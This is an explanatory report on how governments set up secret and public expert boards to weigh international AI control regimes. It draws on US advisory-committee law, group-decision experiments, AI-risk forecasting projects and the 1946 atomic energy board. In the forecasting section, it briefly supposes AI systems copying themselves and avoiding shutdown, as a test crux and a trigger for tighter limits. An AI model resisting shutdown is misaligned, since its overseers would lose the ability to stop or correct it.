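# Classified and unclassified expert boards for assessing international AI governance options

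## What expert boards are and how governments set them up

An expert board is a group of specialists, sometimes joined by officials, that a government or international body appoints to advise it on a question it cannot answer alone. Since the 1940s, governments have used such boards to assess whether states could jointly control a dangerous technology, first nuclear weapons and most recently artificial intelligence. In each case the boards consider a control regime, which is an international arrangement of rules, monitoring and responses to violations that limits a technology.

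In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (the most capable models) and for a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published in November, acknowledges that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone.

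Officials who have to turn such statements into an agreement need to know whether it could work, but other people hold most of the relevant facts. Companies know what their models can do and how much computing power went into them, but they share too little of this information, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Intelligence agencies hold much of what governments know about foreign programmes. Scientists and engineers understand which monitoring methods might work. IFP, a Washington think tank, judged in August 2026 that policymakers are "poorly equipped to measure, understand, and forecast" how fast AI is taking over AI research. A board is one way to bring these people and their evidence together.

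### Four questions for a board

A government may ask a board how large the danger is, what could be verified, which control regimes are possible, or which one to choose. Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, see verification as valuable because it lets countries pursue shared commitments with more confidence that others are upholding them.

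A limit on large training runs shows how much the four questions differ. A training run is the long computation that turns data into a model. The research group MIRI drafted one such limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training.

| Question | What the board would have to find out | Members it would need |
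|---|---|---|
| How large is the danger? | What models above the limit could do that smaller ones cannot, and how likely serious harm is | AI researchers, specialists in biological and cyber attacks |
| What can parties verify? | Whether one state could detect another's forbidden run, and how soon | Chip and data-center engineers, intelligence analysts, former weapons inspectors |
| Which control regimes are possible? | Whether states could register runs, license them, inspect data centers or ban runs above a threshold, and at what cost | Treaty lawyers, diplomats and economists, alongside the engineers |
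| Which one to choose? | How much cheating, intrusion and lost benefit a country should be willing to risk | Officials who can answer for the choice |

A board can settle one of these questions and leave the next open. Even if AI researchers agree that models above the limit would be very dangerous, a minister still does not know whether satellite images would reveal a hidden data center. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested that advanced AI's heavy computing needs may make large projects easier to track, and that automated monitoring may allow close inspection of training runs without exposing secrets. Testing these possibilities takes engineers with access to real hardware.

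The same paper describes regimes ranging from self-reporting by states, as in the Paris climate agreement, to data center inspections modelled partly on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive. The third question therefore depends heavily on the second, because the regimes that are easier to negotiate may be of little use if only intrusive inspection would detect cheating.

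An options assessment compares possible control regimes by feasibility, cost, risk and effect, rather than assessing the danger alone. International work on AI began with the danger, when Britain led 28 countries and the European Union in launching a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Contributors to a later paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) defended starting there, because experience with climate change suggests that a shared scientific picture is an important first step toward collective action. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, treats scientific consensus, verification and the type of agreement as separate subjects.

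Choosing among regimes is a different task, because expertise in chips or treaties doesn't give anyone special authority over how much risk a country should run. Some bodies decline on principle to recommend a choice. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, aims to be "policy-relevant" without being "policy-prescriptive". Other bodies do recommend one. In 1946, the Board of Consultants recommended a single plan for atomic energy to the US State Department.

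### Setting up a board, step by step

A board first needs a convener, the official or body that appoints it, sets its question and receives its report. If the convener is too junior to act on the subject, agencies and companies have little reason to give the board access to their files. The convener's support also has to last. NPR's *Trump cuts to science advisory boards have long-lasting consequences, researchers say* (2026) describes a US committee on long COVID that the government dissolved before its first meeting.

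The convener then writes the terms of reference, which set out the board's question, powers, deadline and form of report. When these are vague, members tend to answer the question they know best. A board full of AI researchers will probably write about the dangers of AI, and a convener who wanted an assessment of governance options will get a second risk report instead.

An expert board has to be small enough for everyone to speak and large enough to cover the subject. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a guide from the US Congress's research service, gives a median of 16 members across 896 federal committees in fiscal year 2020 (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024). A board that lacks a needed skill must take that part of its answer on trust, and leaving out a major point of view gives opponents an easy reason to dismiss the report.

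The capacity in which members serve also matters. In the United States, an outside member may serve as a "representative", who speaks for a group such as an industry, or as a "special government employee", who must use independent judgment on the government's behalf. Agencies check only special government employees for conflicts of interest. An engineer from an AI company could plausibly serve as either, and the choice affects how much weight a reader should give that engineer's view of what inspectors can see.

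Members need a clearance, which is official permission to see classified information, before they can read intelligence. Information is classified when a government restricts its release by law. Without clearances, a board judging whether a rival could hide a training run has to rely on whatever summary an agency chooses to provide. If only some members are cleared, the others cannot test the evidence behind their colleagues' conclusions. Background checks take time, so officials in a hurry to set up a board will be tempted to choose from the smaller pool of people who already hold clearances.

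Expert boards need staff to collect the data, run the calculations and write the drafts. Outside experts usually have other jobs, and US law limits special government employees to 130 days of work in any 365-day period. A board without staff answerable to it may end up editing a text that the convening agency wrote.

A security clearance does not oblige companies to open their sites or share their data. To judge a limit on training runs, a board would want to visit data centers and see records of how companies use their chips. Companies withhold much of this information as commercial secrets, whether or not a government has classified it. The convener therefore has to negotiate access or find a legal power to compel it. Without access, the board has to rely on published papers and company presentations.

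Governments should base the board's deadline on the decision it is meant to inform, such as the opening of a negotiation. Without a deadline, officials may decide before the board reports. Findings about AI models and hardware also go out of date quickly.

The terms of reference should settle whether the report should give one recommendation or several options, and how members record dissent. Otherwise the drafters may play down disagreements that a negotiator needs to know about. The report normally goes to the convener, though a legislature, allied governments or the public may also get a copy. It is easy to ignore if nobody in particular has to respond. Under US law, when a committee advising the president submits a public report, the president or a delegate must tell Congress within a year what became of its recommendations. Stuessy and Marchsteiner note that committees set up in other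 ways have no similar guarantee.

### Temporary or standing, secret or public

A temporary board studies one question and dissolves after reporting, while a standing council takes up many questions over the years. The main American example of a standing council in science is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST).

Either kind can work under one of three forms of secrecy:

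- A fully classified board gives its report only to people with clearance, and the government may not even announce that the board exists.
- A fully public board works from evidence that anyone can check and publishes everything it concludes.
- A board may also publish its main report and put the sensitive part in a classified annex, a secret section for cleared readers.

For the training-run example, the public text could describe the proposed limit and the methods of inspection, and the annex could estimate how large a data center a state could hide from foreign intelligence. If that estimate were published, a state that wanted to cheat would learn how much it could hide. Commercial secrets are harder to place in either document. A company's chip records may need protection without being classified, and a foreign company may not want a government's cleared staff to read its records at all.

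### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

US law limits a convener's freedom over these matters. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972, after finding that advisory committees had multiplied with little consistency or public scrutiny. The Act generally applies when the president or an agency sets up or controls a group to obtain its advice and at least one member is not a federal employee. By fiscal year 2023 there were 1,021 such committees, whose advice does not bind the government.

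A committee must file a charter before it can meet. The charter serves as a public version of its terms of reference. *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the charter to state the committee's objectives, duties, costs, expected number of meetings, the expertise it needs and who receives its advice. The committee ends after two years unless the government renews it or a statute sets another term. Under the same rules, agencies should arrange staff support and access to key decision-makers before they establish a committee.

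Membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and courts can enforce this. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the health secretary's new appointments to the national vaccine panel because they probably broke the balance requirement, according to *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, a *Nature* analysis reprinted in *Scientific American*.

Meetings are open by default. The agency must announce each one at least seven days ahead. The minimum was 15 days until the government revised the rules in December 2025. Anyone may submit a written statement. A federal official must attend every meeting and can adjourn it.

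Under the United States Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022), the president or the head of the agency can close a committee meeting only through a written decision that gives reasons. Those reasons must come from a list of ten exemptions in the Government in the Sunshine Act. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a set of training slides from GSA, the agency that oversees the system, gives classified and proprietary information as examples. An AI board would handle both, and either can justify closing a meeting. The committee must still keep minutes and issue a summary of its activities at least once a year. A classified board can therefore operate under FACA, but the public will know that it exists.

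A convener who wants less exposure has several lawful options. The Act does not cover groups made up entirely of federal employees, committees of the Central Intelligence Agency, or committees of the Director of National Intelligence where the director finds that national security prevents compliance. Committees of the National Academy of Sciences follow separate, lighter rules. Officials may also consult experts one by one if they do not ask for collective advice.

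A court considered that last boundary in January 2026. The energy secretary had picked five scientists for a Climate Working Group that questioned mainstream findings on climate change and met in secret at least 18 times, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). The department argued that the group had only exchanged facts with an official. The judge disagreed, writing that the group had "provided substantive policy 'advice and recommendations'", as quoted in *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* by the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the plaintiffs.

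The remedy was modest. By then the group had published its report and disbanded, and the department said the judge had refused to stop it from using the text. According to the docket summary in the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, the court held that releasing the group's records had remedied the harm. Those records hurt the report's standing because they included emails in which the department's own reviewers called findings "misleading". The case suggests that FACA is better at exposing a secret board afterwards than at preventing one.

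Agencies can also hold fewer open meetings without breaking the law. *Nature* counted 91 open committee meetings at the health department in 2025, compared with a yearly average of 255 over the previous decade.

### Appointment by groups of states

FACA is a domestic law, and international bodies appoint their experts in other ways. For a UN group of governmental experts, the General Assembly sets the question by resolution, and each participating state names an expert who in practice speaks for its government. For a high-level advisory body, the UN secretary-general picks people who serve as individuals, as with the 39 members of the advisory body on AI that reported in 2023 and 2024. States sometimes negotiate a panel's design from scratch, as they did for the scientific panel on AI after agreeing to create it in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. *Proposal for UN Independent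 Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) describes the panel's origin in the Compact.

Each country grants its own security clearances, so a panel with members from rival states will mostly have to work from public evidence. The states that appoint such a panel also have more say over its text. In the IPCC, governments nominate the experts, and their representatives then review key documents line by line with the scientists, who can reject any change that conflicts with the underlying scientific report. This makes the result hard for governments to disown. Ho and colleagues doubt this model would work well for AI, because there is too little research on the risks of advanced AI to protect nominated experts from political pressure the way climate science can. They suggest that the pace of AI may require scientific panels that move faster and have less formal political authority.

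## What theory and experiments say about expert groups

Ho and colleagues' main doubt about the IPCC model is whether scientists can give honest advice when governments pressure them. Scholars of scientific advice have debated this for decades, mostly using case studies, which describe real advisers but can't isolate causes. Psychologists and forecasting researchers have instead run experiments in which groups perform a task. These can isolate causes, but the groups look little like a government board.

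### Where the science stops

Jasanoff's *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of how science advisers shape US federal policy, is a well-known challenge to the idea that a convener can neatly divide the work between scientists who establish the facts and officials who make the choices. According to Jasanoff's own summary, *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, advisers and officials draw the boundary between science and policy as they give and take advice, rather than in advance. The science that regulators use has to meet scientific standards and also justify a public decision, so opponents can attack it on either ground.

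A 1987 paper by Jasanoff describes how opponents usually attack a rule by taking apart the scientific claims behind it and exposing the uncertain ones. The regulator then has to rebuild a plausible scientific case for the same rule. Scientists, officials and interest groups argue over which questions count as "science", because the answer decides who gets to interpret the evidence.

Whether inspectors could detect a training run that breaks the limit depends on policy judgments as well as engineering: how small a run still matters, how long a delay is tolerable, and how many false accusations the parties will accept. A board that calls the limit "verifiable" has made all three judgments, perhaps without noticing. Jasanoff's account suggests that critics will target these unstated judgments. A board could protect itself by reporting how the chance of detection changes with the size of the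 run and the frequency of visits, and leaving officials to decide what level is acceptable.

Jasanoff's *Watching the Watchers* (2013) addresses the problem of who ensures the rationality of advisers whose job is to keep politicians honest. A common answer is to rely on other scientists to catch the advisers' mistakes, but they can't do so when the report is secret.

### Widening the choice or narrowing it

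In *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke describes four kinds of adviser, who differ in how they try to affect a decision. A pure scientist prefers not to give advice, and a science arbiter gives objective answers while staying out of policy, according to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology. The other two are directly involved in policy. An issue advocate tries "to reduce the scope of available choice", as Pielke put it in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, often to one preferred outcome. An honest broker tries to expand the choice, or at least clarify it, so that the decision-maker can narrow it, according to the definition quoted in *Devaluing Science* in The New Atlantis.

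These roles fit the questions a convener can ask an expert board. A board acts as an arbiter when it estimates how long a hidden data center would go unnoticed. It should act as an honest broker when it assesses options. It acts as an advocate when it recommends one plan, as the Board of Consultants did in 1946.

Pielke considers open advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy but objects to "stealth advocacy," in which scientists present themselves as neutral while pushing for an outcome. A board can easily slip into it. If the terms of reference ask for four control regimes and every member already favors data center inspections, the report will probably contain one regime worked out in detail and three that nobody would choose. A convener could test for this by asking whether an official who disagreed with the members could use the report to defend a different choice.

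Personal virtue may not be enough to produce honest brokers. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, published by 4S, notes in describing Pielke's argument that they are more often organizations than individuals. That is a reason to prefer a board whose members disagree to a single trusted adviser. Jasanoff's point still applies to such a board. A limit on training runs can vary in its threshold, penalties, membership and inspection rules, which gives hundreds of possible regimes, so any shortlist of four involves political judgment.

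### Being useful, sound and fair at once

Cash and colleagues studied in 2003 what makes scientific knowledge influential. They drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, and concluded that advice works when institutions or procedures connect experts with decision-makers. The two groups have different ideas of what counts as reliable evidence or a fair process, so someone has to translate between them.

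The advice needs three properties. *From regional climate models to usable information* defines information as salient if it is relevant to decision-makers' needs, credible if it meets accepted scientific standards, and legitimate if it comes from a fair process that considers the values and interests of the people concerned. Strength in two of these does not make up for failing on the third. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* uses nearly the same three tests, which it calls quality, relevance and legitimacy, to study how a committee's design affects its advice.

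For a board on AI agreements, improving one property can damage another. Intelligence reports may make its estimates of foreign data centers more credible to cleared officials in Washington, but Chinese officials, who can't see that evidence and had no say in the process, have little reason to accept the result. Adding members nominated by both governments would increase the board's legitimacy, but some of them might then defend a national position against the evidence. The framework doesn't specify how much of one property to give up for another. That depends on who has to act on the report. A board preparing one country's negotiating position needs less foreign legitimacy than a board writing for both sides.

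### Experts who share a cause

The theory closest to arms control comes from political scientists who studied how experts change what governments want. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue on the subject, called such a network an "epistemic community". It consists of professionals with recognized expertise who share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act
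- beliefs about what causes the problem
- standards for judging evidence
- a common policy project

In Haas's account, expert networks gain influence when leaders are uncertain. Leaders who don't understand a technical problem may not know what their own country's interests are, and they often realize this and look for help only when a crisis hits. The experts then explain the problem, frame the options and identify the points worth negotiating. If members of the network also get jobs in ministries and international secretariats, their views can outlast the crisis. When experts in several countries hold the same beliefs, governments may move in the same direction without anyone forcing them.

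Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applied this to nuclear weapons. American strategists and scientists developed the idea that rivals could make nuclear war less likely by agreeing to limit their own arsenals. The US government chose these ideas as its basis for negotiating, and they spread to the Soviet Union. In 1972 the two countries signed the treaty limiting antiballistic missiles, which are designed to shoot down incoming missiles. By Adler's account, the American group was several factions with enough common ground to unite against their rivals, so a board may not need full agreement to have influence.

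One of Adler's examples shows how a temporary board can have influence through its members. Jerome Wiesner directed the staff of the Gaither study, a 1950s review of US defenses. The work convinced him that it was "not really feasible to protect the American people" in a global nuclear war. He took that conclusion to the president's science advisory committee, which then worked on disarmament.

There are good reasons to be careful with this theory. Haas's own review found that earlier studies had detected "only slight and transitory influence by scientists" on US policy. When experts split into camps, politics tends to decide the issue. Haas also acknowledges that leaders may defer only to advice that serves goals they already had. In the special issue's study of postwar economic planning, experts reached agreement only in areas removed from political conflict. Researchers who pick a successful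 treaty and trace the experts behind it will also miss the networks that failed. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticized most of the research for still studying groups of scientists through single cases, and argued that a network's influence depends heavily on its internal dynamics.

The theory suggests convening a board of like-minded people who will give unified advice soon after a shock. That may increase the board's influence, but it risks making the advice less accurate, because people who share beliefs about causes are likely to make the same mistakes.

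### Why shared errors limit a large board

Simple statistics can show how much shared mistakes reduce a group's accuracy. Suppose that each of *n* members estimates how many months a hidden data center would escape detection. Let *s*² be the variance of one member's error, which equals the average squared error if members don't lean high or low overall. Let *r* be the correlation between any two members' errors, which is 0 when one member's error gives no clue to another's and 1 when everyone makes the same error.

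The variance of the sum of all the errors has two parts. The members contribute *ns*² individually, and the pairs of members contribute *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*². The mean is the sum divided by *n*, so its variance is the total divided by *n*²:

variance of the mean = *s*²(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*)

As the board grows, the first term shrinks and the second rises toward *r*, so the variance can't fall below *rs*² however large the board is. The table uses *s* = 10 months. Its last column gives the number of fully independent members whose average would be equally accurate.

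| Members | Error correlation | Variance of the mean | Typical error of the mean | Equivalent independent members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 68 | 8.2 months | 1.5 |
| 40 | 0.6 | 61 | 7.8 months | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 36 | 6.0 months | 2.8 |

Expanding a group from five members to forty barely improves its accuracy if the members all tend to be wrong together. Five people with different blind spots do much better. With *r* = 0.2, each member's typical error could rise to 13 months before the group of five became less accurate than the group of forty.

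So varied backgrounds can matter more than size if they make members' errors less correlated. A chip engineer and a former weapons inspector will probably overlook different things, but if both rely on the same intelligence briefing, their errors may still be highly correlated. A convener can't measure *r* in advance and has to guess it from where members get their information. The formula also assumes that the group has no shared bias. If members underestimate how long a data center can stay hidden by an average of six months, the group's mean will be six months too low, however many people join.

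An expert board should do more than average its members' opinions. A licensing system and an outright ban can't be averaged, and members also have to come up with options that none of them had before the first meeting. Some facts also deserve far more weight than an average would give them. If one engineer out of five knows that a certain cooling system hides a data center's heat from satellites, the other four should change their estimates, but a simple average would give that engineer's estimate a weight of only one fifth. The argument for holding meetings is that members will share such facts, and psychologists have been testing since the 1980s whether groups do so.

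### Facts that only one member knows

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the classic experiment. In groups of four, 228 students at Miami University in Ohio were asked to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Each candidate had 16 attributes. Candidate A was the best, with eight good, four bad and four neutral, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral.

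In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, Stasser and Titus divided the information so that the four members together had all of it, but none could see alone that A was best. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good points, and no two members read the same good point. The material pushed everyone toward B in some of these groups and split them between B and C in others. The instructions warned members that they might not all have the same information.

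| | Groups with full information | Groups with scattered information |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 18 | 38 |
| Share choosing candidate A | 83% | 18% |

Discussion mostly strengthened the views members already held. In the groups primed for B, support for B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after. Groups split between B and C did no better, although Stasser and Titus had expected the split to force a fuller exchange of facts. Seven groups with scattered information did choose A, and each had at least two members who had favored A from the start.

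Stasser and Titus give two reasons: people tend to raise points that support the option they already prefer, and a fact that more members know has more chances to come up. If each member who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, then in a group of four, a fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time, and a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴).

Later experiments confirmed the pattern. In 2012 a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden profile studies from 25 years of research. Groups mentioned far more shared facts than unshared ones, a difference of about two standard deviations. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups with full information. *Quality of group decisions by board members*, which applies this research to the boards of organizations, cites the meta-analysis as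 evidence that groups often fail to share what their specialists know and stick with the option most members preferred beforehand.

Groups seem to gain little from the time they spend discussing what everyone already knows. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts that everyone had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

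Pooling information is even harder on boards where only some members have clearances. The students failed to pool what they knew even though they were free to say anything, while a cleared member may not describe a classified satellite image to an uncleared colleague. The uncleared majority will form its views from public evidence, discuss that evidence at length and probably carry the decision. Cleared members can disagree but can't explain why. Clearing everyone would solve the legal problem, but the convener would also need to give all members the same intelligence before they form a view, since in the experiment full information helped most groups only when they had it from the beginning.

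Two other experiments tried to get group members to share what they knew. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did better when each member had different clues. Strangers tended to add up their opinions, while acquaintances pooled their information. This is a problem for a temporary board, whose members may meet for the first time when they already have a deadline. Spending a few days finding out what each member knows could help such a board more than writing an early draft.

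The other remedy is to make someone argue against the favored option. In the experiment reported in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but also had more personal conflict. *Uncovering hidden profiles* warns that this conflict could make the decision harder to carry out, and that the benefit may shrink when the decisive facts are harder to find. A board that only advises can perhaps tolerate some personal conflict, as long as its members will still sign the report.

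Discussion can also change how much risk people accept. *A meta-analysis of whether groups make more risky or more cautious decisions* combined 126 results from 33 articles and found that groups overall tend to choose more risk than individuals. This is another reason for a board on AI agreements to let officials decide how much cheating is acceptable, or at least to collect members' views on it privately before they discuss it.

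### Forecasters who tried to agree about AI

The student groups' task had a right answer, whereas experts on AI risk disagree about facts that nobody can check yet. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought two opposed camps together in April and May 2023 to see whether prolonged argument would help.

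Twenty-two people took part. The 11 "skeptics" were two specialists and nine superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of predicting events. The 11 "concerned" participants were all specialists, referred by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and by video call, and wrote forecasts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

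| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned camp's estimate began 250 times higher than the skeptics' and ended about 170 times higher. Many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments. Each camp could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

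Rosenberg and colleagues also had participants look for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would shift people's views the most. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar organization would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the answer was expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. The camps mostly wanted different evidence. Skeptics cared about demonstrations of harmful behavior and new lethal technologies, while the concerned camp's top questions were about progress in making AI follow human intentions.

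Much of the disagreement between the two camps was about how fast AI would change the world and how to reason about it. Both thought that AI better than people at nearly all economically relevant thinking would probably arrive by 2100, with medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned camp. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450. The two camps gave similar odds, 30% and 40%, of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned camp started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived and put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

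Eight weeks of meetings probably won't produce agreement on the size of the danger, but agreement on a control regime could be easier. Members who put the risk at 0.1% and 20% might both accept a rule that tightens the limit on training runs once an AI system has been shown to evade shutdown, since the skeptics said such a demonstration would shift their views. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't test this idea.

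Prolonged argument has had somewhat better results in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had run joint studies with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. They rarely gave up a theory, but many better understood when each side was right. However, these scholars could run a new study to settle a point, which isn't possible for disagreements about the year 2100.

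A convener can't use track records to decide which camp to believe, either. The Forecasting Research Institute had already run a tournament on threats to humanity in 2022, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

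### Larger panels that don't meet

In its newer projects, the institute mostly surveys many more people and skips the long argument. But a pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the institute had only eight experts and ten superforecasters. Its questions were about how fast AI would advance and how that would affect society under several hypothetical conditions. An options assessment could use the same kind of question, such as how likely cheating would be under each inspection regime.

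The main project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys with a panel of 339 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute announced it in November 2025, after completing the first surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public, intended partly for policymakers. The 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff from policy think tanks. A separate survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (2026), with several universities and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, collected the views of 69 economists and 52 AI specialists on AI's economic effects.

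A panel of this size covers more fields than any board could, but its members may still make the same errors. In a study of biological risks, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 skilled forecasters when AI would cross a capability threshold. Most predicted after 2030, but AI crossed it in early 2025. More respondents from the same fields would hardly have helped, because nearly everyone was wrong in the same direction.

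Superforecasters' and experts' forecasts can also diverge as AI advances. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives LEAP's June 2026 results on when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. If a board relied on only one of these groups, its choice would affect how much time it thought it had for negotiations.

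A poorly worded question can do as much damage as a poor choice of experts. In LEAP's first report, a question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress asked panelists to predict how others would later judge events, but the report presented the answers as the panelists' own probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the text after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Officials could misread a board's estimates in the same way if the report doesn't say exactly what question each member answered.

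### How far this carries over to a government board

The hidden profile experiments are good evidence that free discussion can fail, because the researchers controlled who knew what. They are weaker evidence of how often it fails on a real board. The participants were psychology students who met once to discuss an imaginary election, with nothing at stake. Members of a board usually know who the specialists are and can spend months questioning them. Their staff can list every relevant fact and circulate it. A board can also order new measurements, while the students had only the facts on their sheets. On the other hand, the students had no employer to please and no secrets to keep. A board member from an AI company may deliberately withhold a decisive fact.

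The experiments also depended on there being a best answer, which Stasser and Titus defined as the candidate with the most support in the information the group held. A choice between licensing large training runs and banning them has no such answer, because people can agree on every fact and still want different things. Better pooling of information would help a board understand each option more accurately, but it would not settle which one to choose.

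Forecasting exercises are closer to the subject, but their task is less like a board's. Participants give a number, usually alone, and nobody has to act on it. A board has to agree on a text, and its members know that a minister is waiting for it and that a split will weaken it. That pressure can produce real compromise, or it can lead people to sign things they doubt. The Board of Consultants reported in 1946 that its members had come to agree, while the 2023 forecasters did not. But the organizers of the forecasting project had chosen people because they disagreed, and a board's convener could choose people who already agree. The 1946 members were also designing a control system, and people may find it easier to agree on a design than on a probability.

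## The 1946 board on the control of atomic energy

In 1946, the five-member Board of Consultants took 52 days to agree on a plan for atomic energy. The United States had promised to seek an international agreement before it had decided what the agreement should contain. It announced that aim with Britain and Canada in November 1945, and in December the Soviet Union accepted a United Nations commission on the subject. The American delegate to the commission would need a proposal.

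On 7 January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The other members were Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had run much of wartime science policy, the lawyer John McCloy, and General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project to build the bomb. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Byrnes did this partly to keep atomic policy in the State Department and away from Congress.

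Byrnes asked the committee only to study the "controls and safeguards necessary to protect this Government". At its first meeting, the committee decided that safeguards could be judged only as part of a plan, and that other countries would expect the Americans to bring one. Its members didn't have enough time to write the plan themselves, so they appointed the board, which first met on 23 January. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the resulting plan on 16 March. Historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the heads of the committee and the board.

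### Four managers and a physicist

David Lilienthal, the board's chairman, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. Chester Barnard was president of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas was technical director of the chemical company Monsanto, and Harry Winne was in charge of engineering policy at General Electric. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, was the only nuclear physicist. None of the five was a diplomat or a specialist on the Soviet Union.

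Acheson's committee said it wanted "men of recognized attainments and varied background" who could give the work most of their time. It didn't explain why so many board members came from industry, but a top-secret paper from early 1946 suggests a reason. In it, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, said the "secret" of the bomb lay less in science than in engineering experience, good management and the ability to make intricate equipment in quantity. People who had run large technical companies could judge how many inspectors a factory would need, or whether an international body could operate one.

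The managers probably also made the report harder to dismiss. Many officials considered atomic scientists naive. The diplomat George Kennan reported in August 1946 that members of the scientists' movement were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". Zaidi and Dafoe think the report got a hearing partly because the people behind it had support from different groups: liberals trusted Lilienthal, much of the State Department backed Acheson, and the atomic scientists followed Oppenheimer.

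The board started with physics. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Oppenheimer taught the other members and then did most of the drafting. They write that the others knew "very little, if anything at all" about atomic energy. That description is probably unfair to Thomas, since a scientific panel had already consulted him for an earlier report on the uses of atomic energy. The board said that the physics was unfamiliar but that laymen could grasp it.

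The published report gives a simplified version of what the laymen had to learn. Only the lightest and heaviest atomic nuclei release energy on a large scale, the lightest by combining and the heaviest by splitting. Combining powers the sun, but nobody then knew how to reproduce it on Earth. In a chain reaction, a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, which releases more neutrons that split other nuclei. Uranium is the only material found in nature in any quantity that can keep such a reaction going by itself. Thorium can be used to make bomb material, but only with a fairly large amount of uranium. No bomb could therefore be made without uranium, and laymen such as the board's telephone executive could see why a treaty would need to control it.

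The members gave the work nearly all their time for more than seven weeks, and from 25 February they met almost continuously. They wrote that they had been "far apart at the outset", but after a month they agreed on the essentials of a plan. They had all studied the same material, and most of Stasser and Titus's student groups chose well under that condition.

### Access to secrets, and the man who controlled them

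The board visited Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where huge plants separated uranium for bombs, and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. It spent days questioning scientists, industrial experts and geologists. Its members thanked Groves and his staff for "unlimited access to the entire range of facts and activities" that their assignment involved.

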